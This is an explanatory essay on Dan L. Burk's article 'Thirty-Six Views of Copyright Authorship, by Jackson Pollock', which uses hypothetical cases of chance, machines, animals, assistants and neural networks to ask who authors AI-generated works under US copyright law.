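# Dan L. Burk's "Thirty-Six Views of Copyright Authorship, by Jackson Pollock" and the authorship of AI-generated works

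## What does Burk's article argue, and how does it argue it?

Copyright is the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute a creative work, and in the United States it initially belongs to the work's author. The author is usually obvious, but is hard to identify when a computer system produces a picture, a tune or a text that would plainly qualify for copyright if a person had made it by hand. A federal commission advised Congress on such works in 1978, and in 1986 the law professor Pamela Samuelson surveyed the possible owners: the machine, its user, its programmer, or nobody. Interest revived in the 2010s, when machine learning systems, which adjust themselves to statistical patterns in example data, began to produce passable paintings and music.

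Dan L. Burk's *Thirty-Six Views of Copyright Authorship, By Jackson Pollock* (2020) tries to settle who, if anyone, is the author of an AI-generated work, using ideas from criminal law and from tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Burk argues that a machine is never the author, but that one or more of the people behind it may be, if the law can trace the work's form back to them closely enough. Sometimes nobody is close enough, so the work has no author and falls into the public domain, free for anyone to use.

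The article appeared in volume 58 of the Houston Law Review. Burk had posted it on SSRN, an online archive of scholarly papers, in May 2020, about two years before text-to-image generators reached a wide public. He helped found the law school at the University of California, Irvine, and taught copyright and torts there, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam*. Austen Parrish, the school's dean, wrote in *Remembering Professor Dan L. Burk* (2025) that Burk died in February 2024.

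### What the law requires of an author

Under the American copyright statute, a person becomes an author by fixing original expression in a tangible medium, and each of those terms has a technical meaning.

Expression is the particular form an author gives to an idea, such as an arrangement of paint or a sequence of sentences. Copyright protects that form but not the idea, style or method, so a painter who invents a way of dripping paint cannot use copyright to stop others from dripping. Originality is a lower standard in copyright than in art criticism. The expression must come from the author and not from someone else's work, and it must show a minimum of creativity, but it need not be new. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a dispute over telephone listings, the Supreme Court held that hard work cannot make up for a lack of originality.

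Fixation means putting the expression into a lasting physical form, such as paint on canvas. Copyright arises at that moment, without any application, so a picture that stays in the painter's head is never protected. Under the statute, even the first and only canvas is a "copy", meaning a material object, while the "work" is the expression that the object carries.

### One subject from thirty-six sides

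After a short introduction, Burk presents 36 numbered hypothetical cases, which he calls Views, rather than setting out a theory and then applying it as most law review articles do. Each View is a few sentences long and is followed by his analysis. The title alludes to Hokusai's prints of Mount Fuji by way of Roger Zelazny's short story "24 Views of Mt. Fuji, by Hokusai", the source of the article's epigraph. In *Dan Burk on AI, Art & Creativity*, an episode of the podcast Ipse Dixit, Burk traced the article to that story and said he likes using cases because readers learn more about copyright's relation to creative work by watching it operate in practice than by treating it as an abstraction.

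Burk's Views replace Mount Fuji with a painted canvas. From one View to the next, he changes how the paint got there, using a gust of wind, a sleepwalker, an armed intruder, an obedient assistant, a trained elephant, a herd of feral hogs and, at the end, a neural network. The canvas may look much the same in many of these cases, and Burk wants the reader to see that if the legal answers differ, the difference must come from the object's history, not its appearance.

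Jackson Pollock suits the exercise because the real painter dripped, poured and flung his paint, controlling his arm but not the flight of every drop. His ordinary method already mixed control with chance, so a machine with unpredictable output is not wholly new to the argument. Copyright scholars had used him as an example before Burk did. Burk's Pollock is fictional, however, and at various points he dies, takes a degree in computer science and dreams that he is Errol Flynn.

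The form presents the rules piecemeal, so a reader who wants the whole doctrine of, say, intent has to collect it from half a dozen places. James Grimmelmann, in his course page *AI and Authorship*, calls the piece formally inventive and jokingly warns students not to try the same at home. He points them to a 2019 article by Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo for a more methodical and much deeper treatment of the same ground. The form also carries a risk, because a writer who invents the cases decides which facts they contain. Burk limits that risk by tying many of the Views to decided cases, but the fit between his principles and his own hypotheticals is weaker evidence than their fit with what courts have done.

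### Choosing one cause among many

Burk begins with what he calls the simplest answer, which is to treat an AI system like any other creative tool. Nobody proposes a saxophone or a word processor as an author. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) sums up his position as the comparison with a word processor, but this summary is incomplete because a comparison with tools alone would not explain why some machine-made pictures have no author.

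Burk argues that AI seems so different from a saxophone because of how the observer frames it. A pencil would appear to move by itself to anyone who could not see the hand holding it. Similarly, an AI system appears autonomous when the observer leaves out the people who designed the software, set its statistical parameters, chose and formatted the training data, and decided whether the output was good enough.

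Burk takes this point from Carys Craig and Ian Kerr's *The Death of the AI Author* (2021), which he had read as a manuscript in 2019. Craig and Kerr conclude, more radically than Burk, that the idea of an AI author is a category mistake, because authorship is a social and communicative relation. They want lawyers to ask what an author must *be* instead of what an author must *do*. Burk keeps to the second question, which makes his case easier for a court to use and also requires him to say which human did what an author must do.

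Widening the frame does not answer that, because it includes too many people. Besides the programmer and the user, it takes in the painter's teachers, the maker of the paint and everyone whose pictures the painter admired. Burk remarks that the chain of contributing causes runs back to the Big Bang.

Courts have long faced this problem in tort cases. Suppose a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist. The causes in fact are everything without which the collision would not have happened, including the driver, the factory that built the car and the friend who invited the cyclist to lunch. From these, a court picks the driver as the proximate cause, the one the law treats as responsible for the result. Burk argues that naming an author under copyright law requires the same kind of selection, whether or not a computer is involved.

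A court choosing among the causes of a work considers how close each was in space and time, and sometimes one cause dwarfs the others. Beyond that, Burk acknowledges, the choice is one of policy. American copyright exists to promote progress by rewarding people who create, so a court may ask whether a reward would have made any difference to the person claiming it. It may also want to keep facts and natural objects out of private hands. This makes Burk fairly relaxed about cases in which no author is found, because the public can then use the picture freely, whereas in tort law the victim usually bears the loss if nobody is held responsible.

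Burk anticipates the objection that "proximate cause" is then only a label for a decision reached on other grounds. He considers dropping causation altogether and giving authorship to whoever is best induced to create. He declines because closeness to the making of the work still helps courts decide, since someone far away in time and space has less power to bring a particular work about. This defence is modest, but he probably could not claim much more for a concept that tort lawyers have disputed for a century.

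Much of this framework comes from Shyamkrishna Balganesh's *Causing Copyright* (2017), which Burk credits as the most detailed earlier treatment. Balganesh complains that US copyright law has no proper way to ask whether the claimant caused the work. Judges look at the finished object and presume a human cause. When they can't avoid the question, they decide it but call it something else.

One of his examples is *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), about the film *Malcolm X*. An adviser on Islam had suggested extensive script revisions, created two new scenes, translated Arabic and supplied voice-overs. The federal appeals court agreed that he had contributed a good deal but held that he was not a joint author. It said the parties had no mutual intent to be joint authors, and it gave most weight to his lack of control over the film. Balganesh reads this as an unstated ruling on causation. A joint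 author takes an equal share of the copyright, and in his view the judges did not think the adviser's part in making the film justified one.

Burk's remedy is a separate requirement, "copyrightable causation", with two parts modelled on tort law. In a dispute, the claimant would have to prove both "creation in fact", meaning that their acts contributed to the expression, and "legal creation", meaning that the contribution was significant enough given the purposes of copyright.

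Burk agrees with Balganesh about the problem but not the solution. He is wary of formally enacting a causation requirement with burdens of proof, and thinks courts should simply recognise principles they already apply. The two differ less than this suggests, since Balganesh also expects judges, not Congress, to develop the requirement, and doubts that it would much alter what copyright protects. They still differ on who should lose when nobody can show how a work came about. Under Balganesh's rule, the claimant loses. Burk allows that copyright might sometimes waive proof of causation, as tort law occasionally does, and that in other cases the cost of proof is a reason to leave the work in the public domain. He does not say how a court should tell these cases apart.

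### Two chains that end on one canvas

Burk goes beyond his predecessor in his treatment of the author's mind. Criminal law typically requires both an act and a mental state. Taking another person's umbrella is theft if the taker means to steal it, but a mistake if he thinks it is his own. Burk argues that authorship likewise combines an act, fixation, with a mental state, the forming of original expression. He tentatively calls this mental state an "imagination state" to distinguish it from the desires and beliefs that concern criminal courts. Intent is therefore not the mental state that makes someone an author, although it helps connect the act to the person and becomes important when accidents are involved.

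View 1 separates the causal history of the act from that of the mental state. Pollock walks into his studio, sets up a canvas, picks his brushes and colours, and carefully daubs on the paint. Any court would readily call him the author. Two causal chains connect him to the canvas. In the physical chain, his arm moved the brush and the brush laid down the paint. Tracing this chain identifies who made the copy, which is the material object. The chain of expression starts with somebody forming the image and ends in the same paint. Tracing it identifies who originated the work. Because both chains lead back to Pollock in View 1, they are easy to mistake for one.

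Burk then supposes that Pollock is a copyist. The physical chain is unchanged, with the same arm laying down the same paint, perhaps more carefully. But the chain of expression now leads back through Pollock to the painter whose picture he is reproducing. Pollock has originated nothing, and he may also be infringing if the other painter's copyright is still in force. Someone who watched only his hands could not tell whether he was a copyist or an author. A complete and correct account of who physically produced a picture, which people tend to ask about first, can therefore leave its authorship open.

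View 33 applies the distinction to a less clear case, in which Pollock sees a friend's painting, is inspired, and paints his own version. Burk borrows here from infringement law, where judges have long had to distinguish taking ideas from taking form. If Pollock took only the general idea, the expression on his canvas originates with him, but he cannot be the author of anything he took from the friend's particular form. Courts have found infringement even when the copying was unconscious, most famously in the 1976 case over George Harrison's song "My Sweet Lord", and Burk thinks that unconscious copying must likewise rule out authorship of what was copied.

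The difficulty is that all expression has earlier sources. Burk himself mentions the childhood box of crayons, the museum visit at ten and the first glimpse of the ocean at twelve. He replies that influences that pass through a particular mind and personality come out altered enough to count as originating there. He concedes that the line between unconscious copying and unconscious originality is fine, and he does not draw it. Causation alone could not draw it, because the half-remembered museum picture and the unconsciously copied one are both causes in fact of the new canvas. They differ in how much of the old picture's particular form survives in the new one, and a court has to compare the pictures to judge that.

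Sometimes the chain of expression leads to no person. Copyright does not cover facts, and the usual explanation is that facts originate with nobody because they already exist in the world. Burk finds this too simple, since people decide what to measure and how. He says instead that people contribute to a fact but its main cause is the material world, so even the first person to record it is not its author.

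## Can a picture made by chance have an author?

The shape of spilled paint, like a fact, can come more from the material world than from anyone's imagination. Burk nevertheless describes four Views that could all result in the same canvas, and he finds an author for only some of the splashes.

In View 2, Pollock stands in his studio and flings paint at the canvas, and he is the author. In View 3, he goes out and accidentally leaves a window open. The wind knocks over a ladder holding cans of paint, the paint splashes a nearby canvas, and nobody is the author. In View 4, Pollock notices that the day is blustery, sets out the cans and leaves the window open on purpose, expecting the wind to topple them, and he is the author. In View 5, he sets up a canvas, trips over the foot of the ladder and knocks over the cans, and again there is no author.

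### Meaning to paint, without meaning this pattern

These answers depend on general intent, which means intending to make a painting, rather than on physical control. Pollock has less physical control in View 4, where he is away when the paint lands, than in View 5, where his own stumble causes the spill. Specific intent would mean intending to make exactly this pattern. A man flinging paint has only general intent, since he cannot know where each drop will land. The same is true of a man who deliberately uses the wind, whom Burk compares to artists who use weathering or oxidation for effect.

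The distinction comes from criminal law, and Burk uses it to explain a disagreement among copyright scholars. Jane Ginsburg had written that copyright law takes no account of intent, while David Nimmer had written that it must take intent into account. Burk thinks they meant different kinds of intent.

Burk also borrows the idea of foreseeability from tort law. A careless driver is liable for the general kind of harm he should have expected, even if he could not have predicted which bone would break. Similarly, someone who flings paint at a canvas can expect a painting of some sort, while the man who forgot to close the window could not. But Burk also says that if the art materials had belonged to someone else, Pollock might be liable for negligence for leaving the window open. Negligence requires that he should have foreseen a spill. He therefore lacked the intent to make anything out of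 it, and foreseeability adds little to the explanation.

The real Pollock would have objected to some of this. When an interviewer suggested in 1950 that dripping must be harder to control than brushwork, he disagreed and said, "I deny the accident". Burk takes this to mean that Pollock had a general expectation of where the colour would go. Pollock did say that he had a general notion of the result, but he also claimed to control the flow of the paint to a great extent, so he may be a less pure example of chance than legal writers assume. Alan Durham's *The Random Muse* (2002), an earlier law review article on chance in art, cites the art historian Matthew Rohn, who found accidental effects in all of Pollock's abstractions and thought that Pollock generally resolved them by adding something to balance them. This supports Burk's further point that Pollock settled part of the expression after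 the paint had landed, by accepting what he saw or painting on until he was satisfied.

Burk describes intent as strong evidence of authorship but not an element of it. In practice, however, he treats general intent as a requirement. He never finds authorship without it in the chance cases, and by View 36 he writes that there must be a general intent to fix expression.

### A seizure, a dream, a threat and a drug

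Five more Views vary Pollock's state of mind. They add the idea of volition, meaning conscious control of one's own bodily acts.

| View | What happens | Author | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A seizure makes Pollock knock paint onto a canvas | None | He has neither volition nor intent |
| 7 | Mentally ill, he splashes paint in the belief that he is Rembrandt painting *The Night Watch* | Pollock | He controls his movements and means to paint |
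| 8 | Sleepwalking, he dreams that he is Errol Flynn in a swordfight and attacks a canvas with a brush | None | He does not mean to paint, and his volition is doubtful |
| 9 | An armed intruder forces him to produce a painting | Pollock | The threat is only his motive; he still decides what to paint |
| 31 | He takes drugs, flings paint, and later remembers nothing | Pollock | The drugs act on his mind but contain no expression of their own |

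The deluded man is wrong about who he is and what the picture looks like, but he knows that he is painting. The sleepwalker thinks he is fencing, so Burk considers the red streaks on the canvas as accidental as the spill from the ladder, even though they record the movements of Pollock's own dream.

Duress works as it does in criminal law, where a threat may excuse a crime but the person still committed it. Burk adds that the answer might change if the intruder dictated the painting's details, because Pollock would then be carrying out another person's expression.

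Burk's answer on drugs is too broad. He acknowledges that some substances affect motor control, intent or volition, but thinks this would probably not matter to authorship. That is right for a painter who knew what he was doing and forgot it by morning. But a painter too intoxicated to know he was holding a brush is in the same position as the sleepwalker, and choosing to take the drug does not mean he intended to paint.

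### Adopting what chance has done

Burk relies heavily on adoption, a maker's acceptance of an unplanned effect after the fact. The idea comes from a dispute over mezzotints, in this case engravings of well-known paintings no longer in copyright. A rival had copied the engravings as colour lithographs and argued that the engravings were mere reproductions, with nothing to protect. Judge Frank (1951), in *Alfred Bell & Co. Ltd. v. Catalda Fine Arts, Inc. et al*, disagreed. He wrote that the engravings differed enough from the paintings to count as original, and that this would be so even if the differences were inadvertent. A copyist with bad eyesight, or one startled by a clap of thunder, might produce a variation by mistake, and "the 'author' may adopt it as his and copyright it". In a footnote he retold Plutarch's story of a painter who could not get the foam at a horse's mouth right, threw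 his sponge at the picture in a rage, and so produced the foam.

Burk describes this as a case in which the court deemed inadvertent additions original, which is a slight overstatement. Frank had evidence that the engravers never intended an exact imitation, so he did not need his remarks about accidents to decide the case. Lawyers call such remarks dicta, and Burk himself uses the word in a later View. Durham observes that the idea has probably come up more often in law school hypotheticals than in practice.

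Burk uses *L. Batlin & Son v. Snyder* (1976) to show a limit on adoption. The case concerned a plastic copy of an old metal coin bank in the shape of Uncle Sam, whose makers claimed that its differences from the metal bank were original. On Burk's reading, they lost because the differences came from the physical properties of the plastic rather than from anyone's expressive choices.

Read literally, that rule would deny Pollock authorship of his drips, since the way paint puddles and runs after it lands is also a physical property of the material. Burk suggests in a later View that tort law might reconcile the two cases. Tort lawyers distinguish intervening causes that a person's own conduct sets off from those that come from outside, and Burk thinks the accidents in the mezzotint case may belong to the first group and the plastic's behaviour to the second. The facts don't fit this distinction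 well, because thunder comes from outside the engraver's work, whereas the plastic behaved as it did because somebody had put it in a mould. A simpler explanation is that Pollock used liquid paint for how it behaves and kept or covered the results as he saw fit, while nobody chose the differences in the coin bank.

In View 10, paint that misses Pollock's canvases builds up in patterns on the studio floor over the years. Pollock sells the property, and the new owner cuts out a section of the floor and displays it as a "Jackson Pollock original". It might look just like one of his paintings to a casual observer, but Burk finds that it has no author. Pollock never regarded the spilled paint as part of his work. The new owner regarded it as art but had no part in how the paint fell, and adopting a chance result counts as authorship only when the adoption is connected to the act of making. Here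 the pattern came first and prompted the owner to choose it, so he is no more its author than he would be of a curiously shaped stone he found on the beach.

Burk notes that American law gives an artist no clear right to disown a work, so Pollock's best way to stop the sale of the floor might, ironically, be to claim copyright in it. That claim should fail under Burk's analysis, though it would be harder to reject if Pollock had sawn out the boards himself and signed them, because he would then have both caused the pattern and adopted it. Even then, Burk's reasoning suggests that the floor has no author, since Pollock was aiming at the canvas. But the drips fell while he was making paintings, much as an engraver's slip happens while he is engraving, and a court that allowed copyright in the result of the slip might hesitate to refuse it for the floor.

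Marcel Duchamp's claim to authorship of his readymades, ordinary objects that he presented as art, fails for the same reason as the new owner's. Burk allows that the most notorious, a urinal, was perhaps original art, but says it was not original expression because Duchamp did not give the object its form. Duchamp did choose the urinal, but Durham quotes him as saying that he tried to choose objects with his personal taste reduced "to zero".

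### Why leave a picture without an author?

Burk argues on policy grounds that copyright wasn't needed to encourage these works. The urinal already existed for another purpose when Duchamp exhibited it, and Pollock would have tripped over the ladder with or without copyright. Wendy Gordon, writing about infringement, argued that the law should sometimes leave a benefit "where it lies". Burk applies her idea here, which means leaving the benefit in the public domain.

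Christopher Buccafusco's *A Theory of Copyright Authorship* (2016) makes a similar argument and explains that incentives, if they work at all, work before the picture exists. Exclusive rights burden everyone else, and the public gets nothing in return if the creator was not trying to make a work of authorship.

The argument goes a little too far, because it would also exclude the engraver's accidental lines, since copyright did not induce the engraver to jump at the thunder either. The best reply is that copyright may have induced the engraving as a whole, and that separating out the accidental lines afterwards would take work and serve no purpose. Another difficulty is that someone has to notice an accidental picture, keep it and show it to people, and the prospect of copyright might encourage them to do so. This matters more for an accidental photograph or recording, which earns money mainly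 through copies, than for a painting, since Pollock owns the canvas and can sell it without copyright.

### How much of a picture can be accidental?

Burk distinguishes an accident in some details, which a maker can adopt, from an accident that produces the whole picture. He relies on this distinction to argue that the mezzotint case does not help the sleepwalker. But he does not say how much of a picture can be accidental before its maker can no longer adopt it. Suppose Pollock trips halfway through a painting, and the spill covers most of what he has done. He steps back, likes it and stops. If the paint had landed on a blank canvas, this would be View 5. On the half-finished canvas, it looks like the accident caused by the clap of thunder, but larger.

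The amount of accident cannot be the whole test, because Pollock is still the author in View 2, where he planned no part of the exact pattern. The artist's aim at the moment of the accident cannot be the whole test either, since Plutarch's painter threw the sponge in anger. Burk's most useful suggestion is that an author may give up control over how the paint lands but must keep "decisional authority" over what goes into the finished picture. That would make Pollock the author of the half-finished canvas, because he was already making a painting and decided to leave the spill in. The blank canvas is harder to explain, because Pollock had set it up, presumably to paint on, and Burk has to say that Pollock was merely moving around the studio when he tripped.

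Durham retells a story about the artist Jean Arp that falls between making a picture and finding one. In 1916, unable to get a drawing right, Arp is said to have torn it up, let the scraps fall to the floor, and seen in them the composition he had been looking for. If he then pasted the scraps down exactly where they lay, chance had arranged them all. He had found the composition, like the stone on the beach, but he had also been trying to make it and had supplied every piece. Historians doubt the story, partly because the pieces in the surviving collages are carefully pasted and don't overlap. As a hypothetical, it still shows that the difference between making and finding may be small when the maker is looking for something.

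Durham questions the assumption that a work formed by chance lacks something authorship needs. A random spatter is not copied from anything, and it would not exist without the person who made it. The telephone listings in *Feist* were denied copyright because they were so predictable, and a spatter is about as unpredictable as a picture can be. The artist who recognises the value of an accident has also done some mental work. But Durham sees a danger in that last point, because a person can adopt anything he discovers, and copyright is supposed to reward creation rather than discovery.

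Courts have generally been less receptive. In *Toro v. R & R Products* (1986), a federal appeals court held that a lawn care machine maker's arbitrary pairing of parts with numbers was not an original work of authorship. Durham objects that the pairings did originate with the company, and that the court's reasoning would cast doubt on randomly generated music. Burk does not discuss the case, but his approach can answer the objection. The employees meant to label parts, not to express anything, whereas a composer who rolls dice means to write music.

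Another of Durham's examples is harder for Burk. An artist paints with great care but rolls dice to decide the position and colour of every drop. The physical chain leads to her because her hand is steady, but the chain of expression seems to lead to the dice. Burk would presumably call the dice a tool, like the wind in View 4, and say that the randomness is part of what she means to express. But copyright does not protect methods, and choosing to roll dice is choosing a method, so her authorship seems to depend also on her accepting the result. The composer John Cage, who used coin tosses to write music, committed himself to accepting whatever they produced, even when this left some sounds too quiet to hear. He plainly meant to make a piece of music, but he had given up in advance the decisional authority that Burk says an author must keep.

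Durham (2004), in *Copyright and Information Theory*, considers defining authorship simply as the unconstrained selection of one means of expression from an array of alternatives, which would avoid these questions about the mind. This definition could cover some works whose makers left the selection to a random or mechanical process, and the dice painter would probably qualify. But the gust through the forgotten window also produced one of countless possible patterns, so we would still need something like Burk's account of causation to determine whose selection it was.

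Buccafusco, by contrast, defines an author as a human being who intends to produce some mental effect in an audience, such as a thought or a feeling. Any such effect will do, and the attempt need not succeed. A sculptor whose lion looks to everyone else like a house cat is still its author. By the same reasoning, Burk's deluded painter is an author too, even though the painter's *Night Watch* looks nothing like Rembrandt's.

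Buccafusco is stricter than Burk about when adoption can happen, since Burk sets no deadline. In his example, a designer sets out to make a purely functional bicycle rack and finds that it is also beautiful. He may adopt its beauty as his own when he makes the rack, but not six months later because a friend has admired it. By the same rule, Pollock could not adopt the studio floor years afterwards, even if he sawed it out himself. Buccafusco is also more generous than Burk in one way, since the designer had not been trying to make anything expressive. If the designer can adopt the look of his rack on the spot, it is not obvious why Pollock cannot adopt the splash as he gets up from the studio floor.

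All these tests depend on knowing what happened in the studio, which often only the painter knows. Burk concedes that if Pollock hung the accidental picture in a gallery, probably nobody would ask how he had made it. The rule therefore works mainly against candid painters. In View 30 Pollock says that a higher power took over his body and painted the picture, and Burk thinks a court might hold him to that claim and deny him authorship. In lawsuits where both sides agreed that spirits had written a book, courts have similarly protected only the human selection and arrangement of the texts.

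Balganesh's proposal to make claimants prove causation would not help much when the claimant is the only witness. Buccafusco suggests looking at how many design options the maker had, since a wide choice makes it more likely that the maker chose for effect. A painter's options are nearly infinite, so this evidence would favour authorship of a spattered canvas whether the painter threw the paint deliberately or spilled it by accident.

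## Who is the author when a machine, an animal or an assistant makes the picture?

Burk discusses much older devices before he turns to AI. In View 11, Pollock cuts grooves into a copper plate, inks it and presses it onto paper. He is the author of the prints because the plate carries his design to the paper as a brush would. In copyright terms, the plate is the first copy of the work.

In View 12, Pollock builds a machine that daubs paint onto a canvas in a pattern built into its gears. He settled where every daub would go when he designed the gears, though the machine seems to work by itself. In View 13, he puts the pattern on punched cards, which let him change the picture without rebuilding the machine. Jacquard looms used such cards in the early nineteenth century, and Burk treats the cards as a form of software. Pollock is the author in both Views. Anyone who understood the machine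 could work out the picture from the gears or the cards before any paint reached the canvas.

### A jammed machine and a random one

In View 14, the machine jams and splatters colours where Pollock did not want them, and the painting has no author. In View 16, he builds a machine to spray paint at random, and he is the author of what it produces. The two canvases might look alike, and Pollock set up the canvas and switched on the machine in both cases.

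Burk explains that the randomness in View 16 is part of Pollock's plan, as it is when he flings paint by hand. Swinging weights or a feed of stock prices might control the nozzles, but Pollock chose that arrangement. In View 14, by contrast, the fault is an intervening cause that breaks the link between his design and the result.

View 7 differs from View 14 because the deluded painter's own movements shaped his picture, whereas a jammed card shaped the one in View 14. General intent cannot explain the difference, because the Pollock of View 14 also meant to make a painting and started the process that made one. Nor can the gap between plan and result, since the deluded painter produced nothing like the picture he had in mind and is still its author. Even so, Pollock has a better claim to authorship in View 14 than when he tripped over the ladder, especially if he likes the spoiled canvas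 and keeps it. Burk rejects the claim because the accident produced the whole image and not just some details.

Ginsburg and Budiardjo, in *Authors and Machines*, more readily accept such accidents as authorship. They argue that an author must have a conception, or creative plan, for the work and must execute it or control its execution. Someone who executed the work may revise the plan afterwards. They give the example of a painter who spills a can of paint over her seaside landscape and discovers that she is really an abstract expressionist.

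In View 15, a clumsy assistant drops the cards, shrugs, and feeds them into the machine out of order. Burk thinks Pollock might still claim his selection of paint patterns if they remain recognisable, but not their arrangement, which Burk attributes to accident. He does not consider the assistant's claim. The assistant knew the order was random and ran the machine anyway, much as Pollock left the window open for the wind in View 4, so the assistant may have authored the arrangement.

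### The photographer who did not press the shutter

Courts first had to decide whether a machine's picture could have an author when photographers began to claim copyright. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), a company that had copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde argued that a photograph involves no intellectual conception because it merely records an existing object by mechanical and chemical means. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, set the lighting, and drawn out the expression he wanted. The Court left open whether an ordinary photograph, taken without such preparation, would qualify. Burk notes that later decisions have also counted choices about how to operate the camera toward authorship.

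Ginsburg and Budiardjo point out that Sarony apparently left it to his cameraman to choose the moment of exposure and press the shutter. The case therefore supports Burk's view that a machine does not displace the author and that the author need not be the person who operates it.

They also quote an 1879 French treatise in which Eugène Pouillet set out the argument against photographers before rejecting it. According to that argument, once the photographer has set up his apparatus, he "remains a complete stranger to what is taking place", and the light does the rest. This closely resembles the argument that AI systems create by themselves. The argument failed for cameras, but that helps Burk only to a limited extent, because Sarony had settled nearly everything visible in the portrait before the exposure, while someone who starts a neural network may have settled much less.

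### Assistants who obey, improvise or rebel

Unlike a camera, a human assistant could also be an author. Burk varies how much the assistant decides, and in View 23 he has the artist and the assistant swap roles.

| View | Who makes the creative choices | Who does the physical work | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Pollock, in detailed instructions | The assistant sets up and starts the random machine | Pollock |
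| 20 | Pollock, down to the brush stroke | The assistant paints by hand | Pollock |
| 21 | The assistant, using methods Pollock taught him | The assistant flings the paint | The assistant |
| 22 | The assistant, against Pollock's instructions | The assistant sets up and starts the machine | The assistant |
| 23 | The assistant, with Pollock's permission | The assistant sets up the machine; Pollock starts it | By implication, the assistant |

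In every row, authorship depends on who made the choices. The obedient assistant is in effect a tool, so Pollock is the author. Burk compares this rule to agency law, which attributes an agent's acts to the person who directs them. If the assistant were Pollock's employee, the separate doctrine of work made for hire would usually make Pollock the legal author anyway. In View 21, Pollock is not the author because he supplied only methods and general ideas.

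Court decisions fit this pattern fairly well. Ginsburg and Budiardjo describe a 1999 dispute over footage of the *Titanic* wreck. The court accepted that the director could be the author although he had never dived to the ship. He had planned the lighting and camera angles in detail and checked the footage each day. In *Geshwind v. Garrick* (1990), a producer supplied a map and suggestions for a fifteen-second animation of a flight over Japan. The animator did not always take the suggestions, and the court held that he alone was the author.

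The rule does not follow from causation, though. Even an assistant who follows instructions for every brush stroke will add small quirks of his own. An engraver can claim such quirks under the mezzotint case, but Burk reports that courts generally disregard an assistant's, even though they come just as directly from his hand. The reason has to be a policy of keeping the copyright with the person in charge. That policy is sensible, since a painting co-owned by every assistant who left quirks in it would be very hard to license.

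### Hogs, an elephant and a macaque

In View 25, thirty to fifty feral hogs charge through the studio and splash paint over a canvas. The painting has no author. Hogs have some intelligence and control their own movements, but Burk sees no sign that they intend to express anything. He treats them as a natural force, like the wind. Pollock isn't the author either, because he could hardly expect an unlocked door to lead to a painting.

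In View 26, Pollock trains an elephant to hold a brush and fling paint. The elephant is a natural force that he has put to use, and he is the author because he arranged the conditions and taught it the routine. If the elephant kicks over the paint cans instead, the result belongs to nobody. Burk leaves open whether elephants have artistic feelings. Congress has not provided for animal authors, and copyright would not encourage elephants to paint more.

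The best-known real case concerns Naruto, a crested macaque in Indonesia who took photographs of himself with David Slater's camera in 2011. An animal rights group sued Slater on the monkey's behalf, claiming that Naruto owned the copyright. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit because the Copyright Act does not allow animals to sue. It did not decide who originated the pictures or whether Slater was their author. The ruling supports the human authorship requirement only indirectly, because an author would presumably be able to sue.

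Slater's own claim depends on disputed facts, of which Ginsburg and Budiardjo give two versions. If the monkey snatched the camera and started shooting, Slater only supplied equipment, and the pictures have no author. If Slater framed the shot, set the lighting and waited for a curious macaque to press the button, he resembles Sarony, with the monkey in place of the cameraman. Burk thinks the evidence points to the second version.

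### When the machine outlives its builder

In View 27, Pollock has died, and his estate keeps setting up the random machine and selling the canvases as "Jackson Pollock originals". Burk says they are not Pollock's works. The machine's design is only a method, and Pollock can no longer say whether a canvas is what he had in mind or the result of a fault. Running the gear-driven machine after his death is different, because the gears still record a particular picture he composed.

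Burk then suggests that the author may be whoever activates the random machine, "having initiated its operation". But Pollock also initiated the machine's operation in View 23, and this gave him no claim. The two Views can be reconciled if setting up the machine includes choosing the colours and placing the canvas. Someone at the estate then makes the same choices that the assistant made in View 23 and is the author for that reason, though Burk does not give this reason. If an employee of the estate uses the settings Pollock left and only presses the switch, neither the employee (under View 23) nor Pollock (under View 27) is the author, so the canvas should have none.

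View 23 is the sounder of the two on this point. In *Emergent Works*, the law professor Bruce Boyden (2016) imagines two developers with the same music-writing program. One runs it on a private server and sends customers the songs, while the other sells the program for customers to run themselves. If whoever ran the program were the author, the first developer would own the songs and the second would not, which Boyden calls arbitrary and trivial.

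Ginsburg and Budiardjo agree with Burk that merely switching on a machine doesn't make someone an author, but they disagree with him about the dead designer. Their example is AARON, a painting program written by the artist Harold Cohen. He used to start it at bedtime and find about 150 pictures in the morning. They call it a fully generative machine because it needs no creative input from the person who runs it. In their view, Cohen is the author of everything it makes, including pictures he never saw. He died in 2016, and copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, so a picture AARON made in 2066 would have 20 years of protection and one made in 2087 would have none.

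They argue that copyright arises at fixation, whether or not the author approves the result. A wildlife photographer who leaves a camera on a timer and never returns is still the author of the photographs. They add that a machine cannot depart from its instructions. Burk's jammed machine shows that a machine can at least depart from its designer's plan, and after the designer's death it may be impossible to tell when it has. But that is a problem of proof, and Burk treats a similar problem more leniently in View 18, where a timer starts the machine while Pollock is away. He says a long delay there affects only what we can infer about Pollock's intent. If Pollock set the timer and died that evening, he would seem to be the author of the next morning's canvas under View 18 but not under View 27.

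In View 28, the elephant outlives Pollock too, and Burk attributes its later paintings to natural forces. He overlooks the estate, which deliberately brings the elephant into the studio to paint. In View 26, deliberate use of an animal was enough to make Pollock an author, although he had also trained it.

### A neural network trained on Pollock

In View 34, Pollock has studied computer science and trains a machine learning system of his own design on digital copies of his paintings, and it produces a new picture in his style. Unlike the punched cards, his code does not contain the picture, and Pollock cannot predict the output. Burk thinks the example of the random machine has already resolved this problem. Pollock chose the data, set the parameters for developing and accepting the output, and started the process, so he is the author.

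It also doesn't matter that he could not explain how the system produced the picture. Ginsburg and Budiardjo observe that photographers need not understand how a digital camera turns light into an image file.

View 36 sets the same project after Pollock's death, with a computer scientist in charge. Burk models it on The Next Rembrandt, a project that trained a system on scans of Rembrandt's 346 known paintings and generated a new "Rembrandt". Pollock is a cause in fact of the new picture, but he neither started the project nor intended it. His position is the same as in View 35, where human painters take up his methods after he dies, and he is not the author of their work because they take only his style. If the new picture has an author, it is the computer scientist, who selected the paintings, designed and tuned the system, and set it running.

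The computer scientist's authorship, however, does not include Pollock's style or any expression copied from him. If the system reproduces a particular passage of drips from one of Pollock's paintings, that passage originated with Pollock, just as it would if a person had copied it by hand. The copy may also infringe his copyright, a question Burk sets aside.

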